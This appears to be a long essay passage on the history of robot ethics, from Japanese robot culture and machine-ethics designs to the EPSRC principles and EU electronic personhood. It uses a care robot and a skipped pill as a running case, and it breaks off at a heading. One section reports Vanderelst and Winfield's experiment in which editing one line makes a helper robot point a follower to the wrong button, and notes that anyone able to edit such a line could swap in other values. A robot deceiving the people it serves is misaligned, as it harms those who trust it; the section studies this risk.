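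A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Readers usually take Frankenstein's creature as a warning to inventors who overreach. The Japanese tools rebel because their owners treated them badly, so the moral is about how people should use things rather than whether they should make them. A designer who took that moral seriously would focus more on how users behave than on limiting the machine.

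### Who made Japan's robot culture

Naho Kitano gave a fuller cultural explanation in *"Rinri": An Incitement towards the Existence of Robots in Japanese Society* (2006). She drew on animism, the belief that natural things and objects can have a spirit, and on *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, which she linked to the harmony of a community and each member's place in it. On this view, a tool can belong to the social order through its relationship with its owner, even if no one has decided whether it has a mind or rights. Makoto Nakada, who studies information ethics, used surveys to correlate Japanese respondents' opinions of robots with older ideas about fate, nature and sincerity, though such correlations can't show that the older ideas produced the newer ones.

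Selma Šabanović disputed the assumption that Japan's culture came first and its robots followed. For *Inventing Japan's "robotics culture"* (2014), she used interviews, observation and published documents to study how Japanese roboticists worked and how they explained their work, with the robot seal PARO as one of her cases. She found that researchers chose particular traditions, built them into their designs and then presented the robots as a natural continuation of Japanese culture. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson placed more emphasis on the state. In *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018), she examined Innovation 25, a 2007 government programme that illustrated life in 2025 with an imaginary family and its household robot. She argued that this advanced technology supported a conservative view of the family, in which women would have more children while a robot helped with the housework.

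Planning documents give the two of them some support. The Japan Robot Association (JARA), an industry body, set out a programme in its *Summary Report on Technology Strategy for Creating a "Robot Society" in the 21st Century*, which judged Japan, the United States and Europe by their ability to develop products that other nations copy, export them, have a large domestic market and create new ones. A strategy for creating a robot society would hardly have been needed if Japanese society had already loved robots. NISTEP, however, wrote that Japan was "increasingly longing for domestic robots" that could look after older people. By attributing this longing to the whole country, the policy institute was probably both reporting public opinion and helping to form it.

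A defender of Kitano can reply that promoters have to draw on beliefs their audience already knows. A campaign built on household spirits would fail among people who had never heard of them, so successful promotion is some evidence of a receptive culture. That seems right, and Šabanović doesn't deny it, since she argues that culture and robotics shape each other. South Korea is harder for the cultural account to explain. Its officials came up with much the same programme of coexistence, household helpers and new markets without relying on Japanese animism. Like Japan, South Korea had an ambitious electronics industry and a government that wanted to lead in service robots.

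The number of robots in Japan is very weak evidence of whether people there want robots at home, though it is also cited as proof of affection for them. TJF reports that about 40 per cent of the world's 920,000 industrial robots were at work in Japan at the end of 2005, but manufacturers bought those machines to build cars and precision equipment.

Direct comparisons of attitudes have given little support to the stereotype that Japanese people are especially fond of robots. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) surveyed 467 people from seven countries about their negative attitudes towards robots. Americans had the most positive attitudes and Mexicans the most negative, while the Japanese were less positive than the researchers had expected. About half of the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample doesn't represent any of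 the seven countries. Karl MacDorman and colleagues, in *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (2009), compared academics at a Japanese and an American university. The Japanese had more experience with robots, but in tests of automatic associations both groups linked weapons more strongly with robots than with humans.

General attitudes don't help a designer much in any case. Someone can like robots and still object when one interrupts a phone call. Huao Li and colleagues asked a more practical question in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (2019). In an online survey, they gave people in China and the United States household situations and had them select the action that a domestic robot should take. Because the situations set one norm against another, the answers bear on which norm people rank higher, and a ranking is what a programmer needs. (The Moral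 Machine, a much larger survey about self-driving cars, found differences between countries too.)

Survey results like these could be used to choose a robot's default settings by country, so that a robot sold in Shanghai would behave differently from one sold in Chicago. Defaults based on each country's majority would probably annoy fewer buyers than defaults based on the engineers' habits. But the majority may have no stake in a particular household, and online surveys reach few 84-year-olds. People who share a culture can also want opposite things, as the mother and daughter do over the skipped pill.

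Funders have another reason to be interested in cultural differences. *Smart Robot that is Close to One Person for a Lifetime* (2025), a report on a Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) project, lists differences in what people need from robots and in how willing they are to accept them among the project's international challenges. Engineers can adapt a robot to different needs, but where people are less willing to accept robots, a team that has to deliver them may be tempted to try to change people's attitudes instead.

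### Confucian and ubuntu norms for a care robot

Culture can also supply the norms that a robot would follow. Confucian role ethics derives duties from the roles people have towards one another, such as parent and child or ruler and minister. The philosopher JeeLoo Liu applied it to machines in *Confucian Robotic Ethics* (2017) and proposed that a robot's first duty should be to fulfil the role people have assigned it.

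The difference would show in how a robot disagrees. In the *Analects* of Confucius, a son who thinks his parents are making a mistake objects gently and remains respectful if they don't listen. A care robot on this model would keep telling the 84-year-old woman, in private, that she ought to take her pill and speak to her doctor, and it would not report her to her daughter at the first refusal. The difficulty is that the robot would owe the mother discretion as her attendant, but would owe the daughter a report as her deputy. Whoever assigns the role therefore settles most of the dispute, and the daughter will expect to assign it because she pays for the robot.

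Ubuntu is a southern African ethical tradition, often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. In the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's version, actions are right when they honour relationships in which people share a way of life and care about each other's well-being. A robot built on this view would treat the secret as a problem between the mother and the people close to her. It would offer to ring the daughter, or a neighbour the woman trusts, and stay while she explained why she had skipped the pill. It would do this even if it could persuade her more quickly on its own, because part of the aim is to keep the family talking.

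The standard worry about ubuntu is that a community can pressure someone who wants to be left alone. In Metz's version, pressure that ignores what is good for that person isn't care, but a robot might struggle to tell such pressure from care, as some families would. There is also a risk of treating either tradition as belonging to one region. A sensible nurse in Utrecht might do everything described here without having read Confucius or Metz, and plenty of people in Seoul or Johannesburg would want the robot to leave them alone.

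### Ministries, funders and manufacturers

In South Korea, officials themselves documented the connection between ethics and industrial policy. The ministry that commissioned the charter also ran six development projects for intelligent robots, with a budget of around 40 million dollars a year, according to Park, Ko and colleagues (2007) in *State of R&D Projects for Intelligent Robots*. Min Young-gi, a manager at the manufacturers' association, complained to AFP that the charter was too weak, saying the industry needed "practical guidelines, not a broad, non-binding declaration". His complaint is a reason to doubt that the ministry made the charter weak to suit manufacturers.

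His complaint was reasonable, since an engineer can't test a robot for respect of human dignity. It was also convenient for the association, because its members were well placed to influence practical rules. Dawn reports that the association was taking part in a government project on software and technical standards for robots. Manufacturers later also had a part in China's standard for humanoid robots. A company's seat on such a body proves that it had access, but to prove influence, one would have to compare drafts and find a requirement that changed after the company objected.

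Military robots provide a clearer example. In 2006, South Korea unveiled a sentry robot with a machine gun for use on the border with the North. Kim Dae-won, who led the team drafting the charter, said it would leave military robots to separate rules because legal liability might create a hurdle for manufacturers. He thus gave manufacturers' interests as a reason for narrowing an ethical code. In the United States, private investors had long avoided robotics, and many robot makers depended on Pentagon projects. It is reasonable to suspect that this money steered research, although it paid for bomb disposal and reconnaissance as well as weapons.

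Funding research only for civil purposes doesn't stop others from putting the results to military use. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics* (Aicardi, Akintoye and colleagues, 2020) discusses this problem in the Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded on that condition. Researchers in part of the project developed tools for controlling robots with models of the brain, and made them open and easy to adapt. Their colleagues worried that someone else could use the tools for military or other harmful purposes. The project's ethics group responded with a broader policy on such uses than the EU required.

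Civilian funders can also favour robot autonomy over operator control. In February 2014, roboticists, ethicists and lawyers met at a workshop in Utrecht to discuss robots for care and companionship. Rommetveit and colleagues' report on the workshop described an "official vision" of ever more autonomous robots in European policy papers. This vision helped to set funding priorities, and everyone in the field had to measure their expectations against it. The roboticists' daily work differed from the vision. One of them, who used robots in therapy with autistic children, said that the children experienced the robot as autonomous while a hidden researcher helped to run it.

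Another roboticist called the official vision politically overdetermined and flawed. He wanted "controlled autonomy", in which humans stay in command and the robot shifts between degrees of independence, recognises when it is in trouble and calls for help. According to the report, this approach lacked the institutional support to move forward. The evidence comes from one workshop with a handful of roboticists, and the report paraphrases most of their remarks from notes. It does show how a funder can shape a robot's values without writing any norms. If nobody funds research on safely handing control back to a person, a care home can't buy a robot that does it well.

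Japan's later plans follow the same pattern. In the Moonshot International Symposium's *Expanding frontiers through co-evolution of AI and robots*, a government working group proposed a national goal for what robots should be able to do by 2050, considering public acceptance, social demand and technical trends. In the table of contents, ethical, legal and social issues share page 25 with security, international collaboration and cooperation with other groups. Page counts are crude evidence, but so little space suggests that the group did not expect to debate whom the robots should obey.

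Critics of voluntary codes argue that they postpone regulation, and the sequence of events in South Korea is consistent with this. In December 2020 the government issued ethical standards for AI that were not legally binding, and said it wanted the industry to regulate itself. That same month a company launched Lee Luda, a chatbot that soon produced offensive comments and disclosed personal data. The country's privacy authority fined the company in April 2021 under an existing data protection law. A general AI law came into force only in January 2026, and it too encourages companies to set up ethics committees, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

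Still, the order of events doesn't prove that the voluntary standards caused the delay. Members of parliament proposed several AI bills in those years, and a combined bill stalled in 2023 while companies objected that its duties for high-risk systems were too strict and civil society groups objected that it was too permissive. The robot charter supports the critics' case even less, because nobody adopted it and so it can't have reassured anyone for long.

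Rules written without companies also have a weakness, as the gaps in the roadmap's sentence on operator control show. In *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design*, Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione (2021) started from the ethics of self-driving cars and matched each ethical requirement with technical challenges and possible approaches. For safety, they asked for a specification of how the system behaves once its autonomous operation is disabled. Only people who know the machine can write that specification, particularly for a robot that cannot simply stop.

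The same paper also suggests a limit to technical knowledge. Its three authors separately ranked the importance of each ethical requirement for different kinds of robot, and their rankings varied with their perspectives and experience. They concluded that such assessments need teams from several disciplines. If three specialists who had worked through the same literature together ranked the requirements differently, a committee of manufacturers has no special claim to settle the ranking for the mother, the daughter and the care worker.

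## 2005–2019: moral rules programmed into robots

The charters and roadmaps of the 2000s addressed the people who make and use robots. During the same years, a smaller group of philosophers and computer scientists worked on how to make a robot apply ethics itself, the problem Veruggio had put off. Their field, machine ethics, took shape at a 2005 symposium of the American AI society AAAI. In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen supplied the term "artificial moral agent" for what the field hoped to build. Most of the debate concerns Moor's explicit ethical agents, which reason with moral norms.

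### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

In 2005, Allen, Wallach and Iva Smit distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches to giving robots ethics. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) used these categories to survey 48 designs for ethical machines.

In a top-down approach, people state the moral theory or rules first and engineers translate them into code, as the manufacturers do in Asimov's stories. The robot's values come from whoever wrote the rules and also from the engineers, who have to interpret them because moral rules are rarely detailed enough for a program. The robot's behaviour is predictable, but Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that interpreting the rules can lose or distort their meaning.

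In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples that people have labelled as right or wrong. Its values come from the people who select and label the examples. The machine may learn the wrong rule, or fail to extend a good one to cases unlike its examples. In 2005, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki of Hokkaido University proposed a version that would search the web for what people had considered acceptable and use statistics to work out an answer. Its values would come from the people who wrote about such things online.

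Hybrid approaches combine programmed rules with learning from cases. People might fix a list of duties and let the machine learn from cases which duty should take priority when they conflict. Because the robot's values then come from two sources, it is harder to tell whose judgement was at fault when it does something objectionable.

(Writers don't always use the labels the same way. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, a 2019 overview, call learning from cases "top-down" and fixed rules "bottom-up".)

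### The Andersons' medication robot

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built what they believed was the first robot to choose its actions using an ethical principle. *Robot Be Good*, their article in *Scientific American*, describes using Nao, a small humanoid robot, to bring a patient medicine and remind her to take it. If she refuses, the robot can accept her decision, remind her again or e-mail an overseer, typically a doctor.

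The Andersons think of ethical decisions as a balance between *prima facie* duties. These are duties that people should normally fulfil but that another duty can sometimes override, as when someone breaks a trivial promise to prevent serious harm. Their robot has three: to make sure the patient benefits from the medicine, to prevent the harm that missing it could cause, and to respect her autonomy. The robot violates her autonomy if it nags her or notifies the overseer too soon.

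The Andersons had a learning program derive the rule for balancing these duties. They gave it cases in which people had already judged what was right, and it used inductive logic to find a general principle that fitted those judgements. Under this principle, the robot should challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare. The learning took place during design, so the finished robot applied a fixed rule.

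The overseer enters five things: when the medicine is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm takes to develop, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how long before that benefit is lost. The robot uses these to calculate how far each duty is satisfied or violated, and it recalculates as time passes. It issues a reminder once the principle favours reminding the patient. It notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

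Invented numbers can illustrate this for the 84-year-old woman who skips her pill. Each duty scores from +2 (fully satisfied) to −2 (severely violated) in whole steps. Her doctor enters that the pill is due at nine and that missing it causes severe harm after eight hours. If the robot accepts her refusal at nine, it scores +2 on autonomy and 0 on preventing harm. By one o'clock, half the time has passed, and accepting her refusal scores −1 on preventing harm. The principle now favours a challenge, so the robot reminds her. If she still refuses, it e-mails the doctor. For a vitamin tablet, the doctor might enter no harm from missing it and a small benefit from taking it. Accepting her refusal could never score worse than −1 on benefit, which is not severe, so the robot would neither challenge her nor notify anyone.

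The daughter's instruction to report everything is not part of this calculation. She would receive reports only if the family made her the overseer, and then she would also enter the figures for harm. If anxiety led her to exaggerate them, she would get her e-mail sooner without changing the principle. Her mother's request for secrecy counts for little more. None of the three duties is a duty of confidentiality, so the request counts only as part of the mother's autonomy. In the learned principle, any failure to prevent harm outweighs autonomy.

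That ranking comes from the people who judged the cases. The Andersons wanted cases on which applied ethicists agree, and one ethicist on the project supplied the training examples for a later eldercare robot. Other people might rank the duties differently. Most participants in Draper and Sorell's focus groups put autonomy first unless serious harm threatened, whereas under the Andersons' principle a lost benefit must be serious to override autonomy but a harm need not be. The system also assumes a competent adult patient, so it offers no guidance if the woman's mental abilities are failing.

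The Andersons later tested their method by asking five ethicists whether they agreed with a machine's decisions in several domains. Winfield and colleagues report that agreement ranged from 75 to 100 per cent. The most contested domain was whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal as final or try to change the patient's mind, which is the choice the medication robot makes. Ethicists can check whether a machine's decisions match their profession's views, but patients might still object to those views.

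The Andersons hold that machines should not act on their own where ethicists disagree. This is a reasonable safeguard, though someone has to decide how much agreement is enough. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that not acting is also a moral choice. For example, doing nothing about the skipped pill in effect favors the mother.

A consensus on medical duties would also leave open whom the robot works for. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, asked whether a care robot acts for the person in front of it, for the medical provider or relatives who bought it, or for the wider community. They thought the robot might have to withdraw from the exchange in some conflicts and leave people or institutions to represent their own interests. In the pill case, the robot could then tell the mother that it can't promise secrecy and that she should speak to her daughter herself.

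### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin worked on armed robots, which the European roadmap had left out of its call for operator control. His book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) describes an "ethical governor", a part of the control software that checks the robot's proposed actions and blocks any that break a constraint. The constraints come from the laws of war and from rules of engagement, a military's orders about when its troops may use force. Arkin argued that robots could avoid some human failings on the battlefield, such as rape and pillage.

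This is a top-down design, and its rules have more formal authority than the judgements of a few ethicists because states negotiate the laws of war. But one side writes the rules of engagement, and its commanders can tighten or loosen them for a particular mission, so two armies could install the same governor and get robots that behave quite differently. Civilians in the area have no part in writing the rules of engagement and depend for protection on the laws of war, which take precedence.

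Arkin also planned for disagreement between the robot and its operator. The operator can override the robot's built-in ethical constraints, but a second component, the responsibility advisor, records the override. Unlike the European roadmap's black box, Arkin's record is mainly about a human decision.

The record is useful only if someone outside the operator's control reads it, and in wartime the first reader would probably be the operator's own army. The record also covers only cases where a person overruled the machine. If the governor wrongly allowed an attack, there would be no override to record, and investigators would have to look at whoever wrote or programmed the constraints.

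Winfield and colleagues call the governor the earliest proposal of its kind and note that Arkin had not tested it on real robots. In 2017, Arkin and two colleagues tested a gentler version, in which a robot watched conversations between a patient and a healthcare advisor. It could detect how loudly the patient was speaking, whether he had stood up to leave and whether the advisor had asked him to take a medicine. In one scenario, it warned the advisor that, according to records, the patient had reacted badly to the drug. This governor was meant to restrain the behavior of the people in the room as well as the robot's. Someone had decided in advance that the robot should intervene when a patient yells or walks out, and some patients would disagree.

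As of 2019, Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, including this one and the Andersons' work. In another, Selmer Bringsjord's team had a robot guard a prisoner of war and choose whether to respond to an attack with violence. The robot used a logic, which researchers can check formally, of forbidden, permitted and obligatory actions. A fourth robot could decline instructions that would harm it. All five demonstrations took place in laboratories, and the robots' ethics were very limited.

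### Winfield's robots and the change to one line

The fifth demonstration came from the Bristol roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues. Their robots simulate the result of each available action, then choose among the predicted results. Winfield called this mechanism a consequence engine. In 2014, his team gave such a robot a dilemma with no clearly better choice between the people it might help. A New Scientist headline described a robot "paralysed by choice of who to save". Winfield concluded that it is a fallacy to expect robots to resolve ethical dilemmas better than humans.

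A moral philosopher who commented on the 2014 work said that, because nearly every moral theory gives some weight to consequences, the robot could take account of "one kind of moral consideration", even if it couldn't determine the right action overall.

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), presented at a conference in 2018, Vanderelst and Winfield investigated how easily such a robot could go wrong. Two Nao robots played a game in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two buttons on the floor, one correct and one incorrect. The first robot stood in for a human who did not know which button was correct. The second robot knew, and was meant to help the first.

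About once a second, the helper considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button. It inferred the "human's" goal from the direction of movement and predicted where both of them would end up after each action. It assumed that the "human" would always follow its pointing. It then gave each of the two a score for each predicted result:

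$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

Here *d* is the final distance from the incorrect button. The score is about 0.08 on that button (*d* = 0) and more than 0.99 at a distance of 1. The helper intervened with the highest-scoring action if the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

Everything then depended on whose score the helper used. Vanderelst and Winfield changed that one line of code and left the rest alone:

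| Version | Score the helper maximises | What the helper did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's | Waved and pointed to the correct button if the human was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the human chose |
| Aggressive | The human's, with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the correct one |

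The "human" in these trials was a robot programmed to follow the helper's advice, so the experiment cannot show how often real people would be deceived. It does show that a robot needs the same knowledge to exploit someone as to help them. A robot that understands what its patient wants and whom she trusts can comfort her or manipulate her, and the code for predicting her behaviour may be identical in both cases.

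Anyone who can edit the scoring line, such as a manufacturer, a hacker or an employee with a password, can replace the developer's values without rebuilding the robot. Winfield later described ethical rules that take up a few lines of code as a "single point of vulnerability". Padding on a robot's arms is harder to turn against the user, because nobody can change its purpose over a network.

A developer might respond by spreading the values through a large learned model, where no single line contains them, but that would also make them harder for an inspector to find. Short, explicit rules are easy to read and change, as are the robot constitutions that developers later wrote in ordinary language.

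Vanderelst and Winfield considered a technical safeguard: the robot would check its ethical rules against a secure server and shut down if they did not match. They doubted that this would stop a determined hacker or an unethical designer, and concluded that preventing misuse requires law. The server would also concentrate power in whoever ran it, since they would decide which rules counted as authentic. A family with a good reason to change a rule, and perhaps the mother's consent, would need the server owner's permission.

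In their 2019 overview, Winfield and colleagues suggested that, ideally, a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of civil society should examine a robot's rules before it goes into use. Where a robot learns its rules, the panel would examine the training cases instead. People would then review every ethical decision the robot made during a probationary period. Such a panel would include people whom the Andersons' method leaves out. The proposal still needs a way to settle disagreements within the panel, such as when users and ethicists want different rules.

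### The dispute over artificial moral agents

Some critics thought that nobody should build these robots for sale. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined seven reasons that machine ethicists had given for their work and rejected all of them. Eight machine ethicists and commentators, including Winfield and both Andersons, wrote separate replies in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). Several of them agreed with the critics on particular points.

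**Inevitability.** Wallach and others had argued that robots would need moral reasoning because they would enter places where moral questions arise. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that being in a morally charged situation doesn't mean having a moral role. A therapy dog works in a care home without reasoning about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, only advises the human operator, who decides what to do. The philosopher Fabio Fossa objected that Corti is a poor test because it supports a person. If someone automated the operator's whole job, the machine would take over the moral role too. Fossa is right, but people still decide whether to automate the job, so his argument doesn't show that artificial moral agents are inevitable. Winfield agreed with the critics that such agents are not inevitable.

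Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argued that machine ethicists who want to prevent harm should build safe robots and simply call them safe. A sensor on a lift door and a guard on a lawnmower prevent harm without moral reasoning. Fossa replied with the case of a patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating. A robot that keeps feeding her without injuring her is safe, but she may still think that it wrongs her. This is probably the best reply in the exchange, because it shows that a safety standard can fail to specify whose wishes the robot should follow.

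People can also disagree about what safety requires. Adam Poulsen proposed a wheelchair that gives an impatient user control over speed and direction but locks him out if he is about to hit something. Arnold and Scheutz describe a vehicle for children that therapists preferred not to have prevent every collision, so that the child would learn to steer and become less dependent.

Machine ethicists had argued that engineers can't foresee everything a complex robot will do, so the robot needs moral competence of its own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where people use such machines. For example, nobody can predict the next move of the Go program AlphaGo, but it can do no harm on a Go board. The philosopher Erica Neely doubted that this would work for general-purpose machines, which would meet many kinds of situations. Winfield rejected the argument from complexity because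 every robot is somewhat unpredictable in the real world, especially around people, so complexity gives no special reason to build moral agents. For a robot with one job in one building, restricting where it is used seems more practical than giving it moral competence.

**Public trust.** The critics asked whether the public should trust the algorithm, the designer or the development process, since each requires a different kind of openness. They also found it inconsistent to call a machine unpredictable and then ask people to trust it. The Andersons replied that an explicit principle lets a robot justify its actions. Winfield doubted that ethical robots would win more trust and thought that explanations mattered more. An elderly person should be able to ask her robot what it would do if she forgot her medicine, and get an answer in plain language. In the pill case, the mother could then find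 out about the e-mail to her doctor before confiding in the robot.

**Preventing immoral use.** One reason given for building robots with moral judgement is that they might refuse to help someone do wrong. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagined a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car's breathalyser won't let it start. They also asked whether a care robot should fetch an elderly person a fourth glass of wine. Neely, who thought preventing immoral use was a bad reason for building moral agents, said the answer depends on the robot's purpose. In Neely's view, a machine that merely extends its owner's reach should bring the wine. A robot that the person has accepted as a guardian of their health should probably refuse, unless the person is dying and the aim is comfort. The Andersons would have the robot contact the doctor in the situations the doctor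 has specified.

Neely's answer is sensible but depends heavily on who defines the robot's purpose. A daughter who buys a "care robot" and a mother who thinks she has been given a helper would get different answers about the wine.

**Better moral reasoners.** The computer scientist James Gips had written in 1994 that few people live as moral saints but a robot could. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins objected that calling a machine a better moral reasoner requires a standard of moral truth, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one and how anyone could know it. They also feared that people who hand moral decisions to machines would lose practice in making them. The Andersons replied that evolution has inclined humans to favour themselves and their own group, and that engineers can build machines without this bias. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas thought that human rights and democratic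 law already provide a minimum to agree on. Neely answered the worry about lost practice by pointing out that people who own calculators still do some arithmetic themselves.

Rosas's minimum would rule out a robot that beats its patient, but it gives little help in the case of the skipped pill, because both sides can appeal to respectable values. Winfield denied that existing machines reason better than humans about morality. A machine without self-interest can still serve someone else's interests. In Vanderelst and Winfield's competitive robot, the "own" score did not reflect any feelings and could equally have stood for the manufacturer's profits.

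**Understanding morality.** The last reason was that people would learn about ethics by trying to program it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that emotion, circumstances and evolution all shape human moral judgement, so a program based on ethical theory reveals little about how people make moral judgements. Winfield defended his models as a small beginning that can provide insights that are hard to get from human subjects. The Andersons hoped to discover principles that ethicists follow but have never stated. This reason supports research, but it doesn't justify using the resulting robots in care homes.

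Van Wynsberghe and Robbins called for a moratorium on selling robots that claim to have ethical reasoning skills, while allowing academic study to continue. Winfield considered this premature because commercial development had not begun. In *Making moral machines*, Formosa and Ryan (2021) reviewed the arguments on both sides and concluded that there are strong reasons to continue developing artificial moral agents responsibly. The moratorium would also have been easy to avoid. A company could stop claiming that its care robot reasons ethically and still sell it with a default that favors the daughter, such as reporting every missed pill.

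## 2010–2026: keeping people answerable for what robots do

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wanted engineers to build safe robots and leave moral judgement to people. That leaves open which people are answerable when a robot does harm. Some researchers say a robot is a tool, so the people who make and use it bear all the moral responsibility.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) defended the bluntest version of this view in *Robots Should Be Slaves*. She argued that when a tool causes damage, the fault ordinarily lies with the operator. If the tool was badly built, the fault may lie with the manufacturer, and the operator can sue. By "slaves" she meant servants that people own, but many readers thought she was excusing cruelty. In *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, she said she regretted the paper's title.

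Bryson worried that organisations would use machines to shed their duties. Her example is a railway station without staff. When a train fails to make its stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or find a taxi for a passenger with a flight to catch. The company saves a salary and lowers the service it owes from what a reasonable person could do to what a machine can do.

Her default rule works well when one person controls the tool. But with the home robot NEO, the owner requests the chore, a remote employee may control the arms, and the company writes the software. Blaming the operator would mean blaming the employee, who probably has the least influence over how the robot works.

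### The EPSRC principles

In September 2010, the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its counterpart for the arts and humanities held a retreat on robotics. The participants, who included Bryson and Winfield, wrote five rules for the people who design, sell and use robots. The EPSRC put them online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, later printed them with their commentary. In short:

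1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should make them safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use an illusion of emotions or intent to exploit vulnerable users.
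5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group meant its first three rules to correct Asimov's laws, which address the robot. Asimov's Third Law has a robot protect itself, while the corresponding EPSRC rule protects people from badly made robots. The group also deleted a phrase that would have let owners and manufacturers give robots "self-defence" features, such as electric shocks for thieves.

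For the fifth rule, Boden and colleagues suggested a register like the one for cars, perhaps only for robots that roam outdoors or work in places such as schools and hospitals. Alternatively, every robot could have a searchable online licence naming its maker and the person who acquired it. The named person would not necessarily bear all the blame, since designer and user could share liability if a design fault and the user's modification together caused an accident. The register would help an injured person begin to find out who was responsible.

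Bryson (2016) recalled in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the research councils held the retreat because officials feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, seriously damaging the economy. The officials wanted the media to pay more attention to the safety of robots. By her account, it was the academics who insisted that robots are not responsible parties and that nobody should deceive users about what robots can do. Both sides knew that this would anger some prominent roboticists. Bryson is defending work she took part in, but she is frank about the sponsors' motives.

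The principles are much clearer about who is responsible for a robot than about whose wishes it should follow. The commentary on the second rule discusses a care robot that watches a vulnerable person day and night and sends the data to a hospital. The group wanted designers to balance the medical benefit against the person's privacy and right to refuse treatment, and suggested off-switches as one way to do this. It did not say how to weigh these considerations, so the designer would still have to decide what happens when the 84-year-old woman skips her pill.

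### What the critics found missing

In April 2016, participants at a workshop in Sheffield reviewed the principles. Prescott and Szollosy (2017) report in *Ethical principles of robotics* that the participants voted on fourteen possible changes and agreed unanimously that the text should be amended through a thorough and inclusive process. Bryson accepted that people should be able to update it, but thought policies work only if they are hard to change.

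The most practical criticism came from the philosopher Paula Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*. She imagined a hospital robot that helps elderly patients to drink without spilling anything or scalding anyone. But patients who drink more may wet the bed, so staff fit catheters, and some of these patients never regain continence and need specialist accommodation when they leave. Others fall on the way to the toilet. The robot has met its specification throughout, and a register that names one responsible person would be of little use to these patients. Boddington thought identifying a single such person in this setting might be unrealistic.

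She also pointed out that a healthcare assistant with many responsibilities may be replaced by a robot that has none. The assistant's duties then pass to someone else or are overlooked. A failure that the hospital would once have treated as carelessness may start to look like an equipment problem.

Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, objected that the rules mix existing legal obligations with new ethical demands, so a manufacturer can't tell from the word "should" whether ignoring a rule would lead to a lawsuit or only to disapproval. *Reflections on the EPSRC principles of robotics from the new far side* adds that the principles lack a clear yet flexible definition of a robot. Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, thought they relied on an outdated and oversimplified idea of the human being, though accepting this would not obviously change what a court or an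 engineer does.

The psychologist Tony Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, attacked the tool view itself. He accepted that most current robots are little more than tools, but he thought that a robot could also be a companion, and that future robots might have real psychological capacities. He doubted, too, that a visible machine nature would stop people from getting attached. In a famous 1944 experiment, viewers of a film of moving geometric shapes saw characters with intentions. (Prescott disclosed that he was a director of a company developing companion robots.)

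Bryson pointed out that people respond emotionally to characters in novels without believing that they exist, so a robot can presumably comfort someone without deceiving her. A user's attachment to a robot doesn't shift responsibility from the maker to the robot. But it may make the user slower to complain or switch the robot off, which increases the maker's responsibility.

### Electronic persons

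On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission for civil law rules on robotics. Parliament held that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. It wanted each person's liability to reflect the instructions they had given and the robot's autonomy, with more liability for someone who had trained the robot for longer.

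Parliament attached model codes, including a "licence" for designers and another for users. Designers should fit obvious kill switches, make the robot's decision steps traceable and ensure that people can recognise it as a robot. Users may not turn a robot into a weapon, and they should switch off video monitors during intimate procedures. They may not collect or disclose anyone's personal information without that person's explicit consent. Few early codes come as close as this consent rule to ranking one person's wishes above another's. In the case of the skipped pill, it favours the mother, because her daughter could not have the robot report everything unless the mother had agreed.

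The press was more interested in a different passage, in which Parliament asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, creating a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Robots with this status would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. A company is already a legal person, although it has no mind, and it can own money, sign contracts and pay damages. A robot with its own fund could likewise compensate a victim without anyone having to prove which programmer made the mistake.

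In April 2018, more than 150 specialists in robotics, AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against the proposal. They thought it overestimated what robots could do, and they rejected the comparison with companies because humans direct a company. Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had warned in 2017 that people could use electronic persons as a liability shield. A manufacturer could sell a dangerous robot whose fund held very little money, and the victim would have nobody else to sue.

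That objection seems decisive unless the law also forces somebody to pay into a compensation fund. The same resolution proposed such a fund, along with compulsory insurance, and these could pay victims without making the robot a person. The Commission never proposed the new status, and in October 2020 Parliament itself declared that AI systems have no legal personality.

### The responsibility gap

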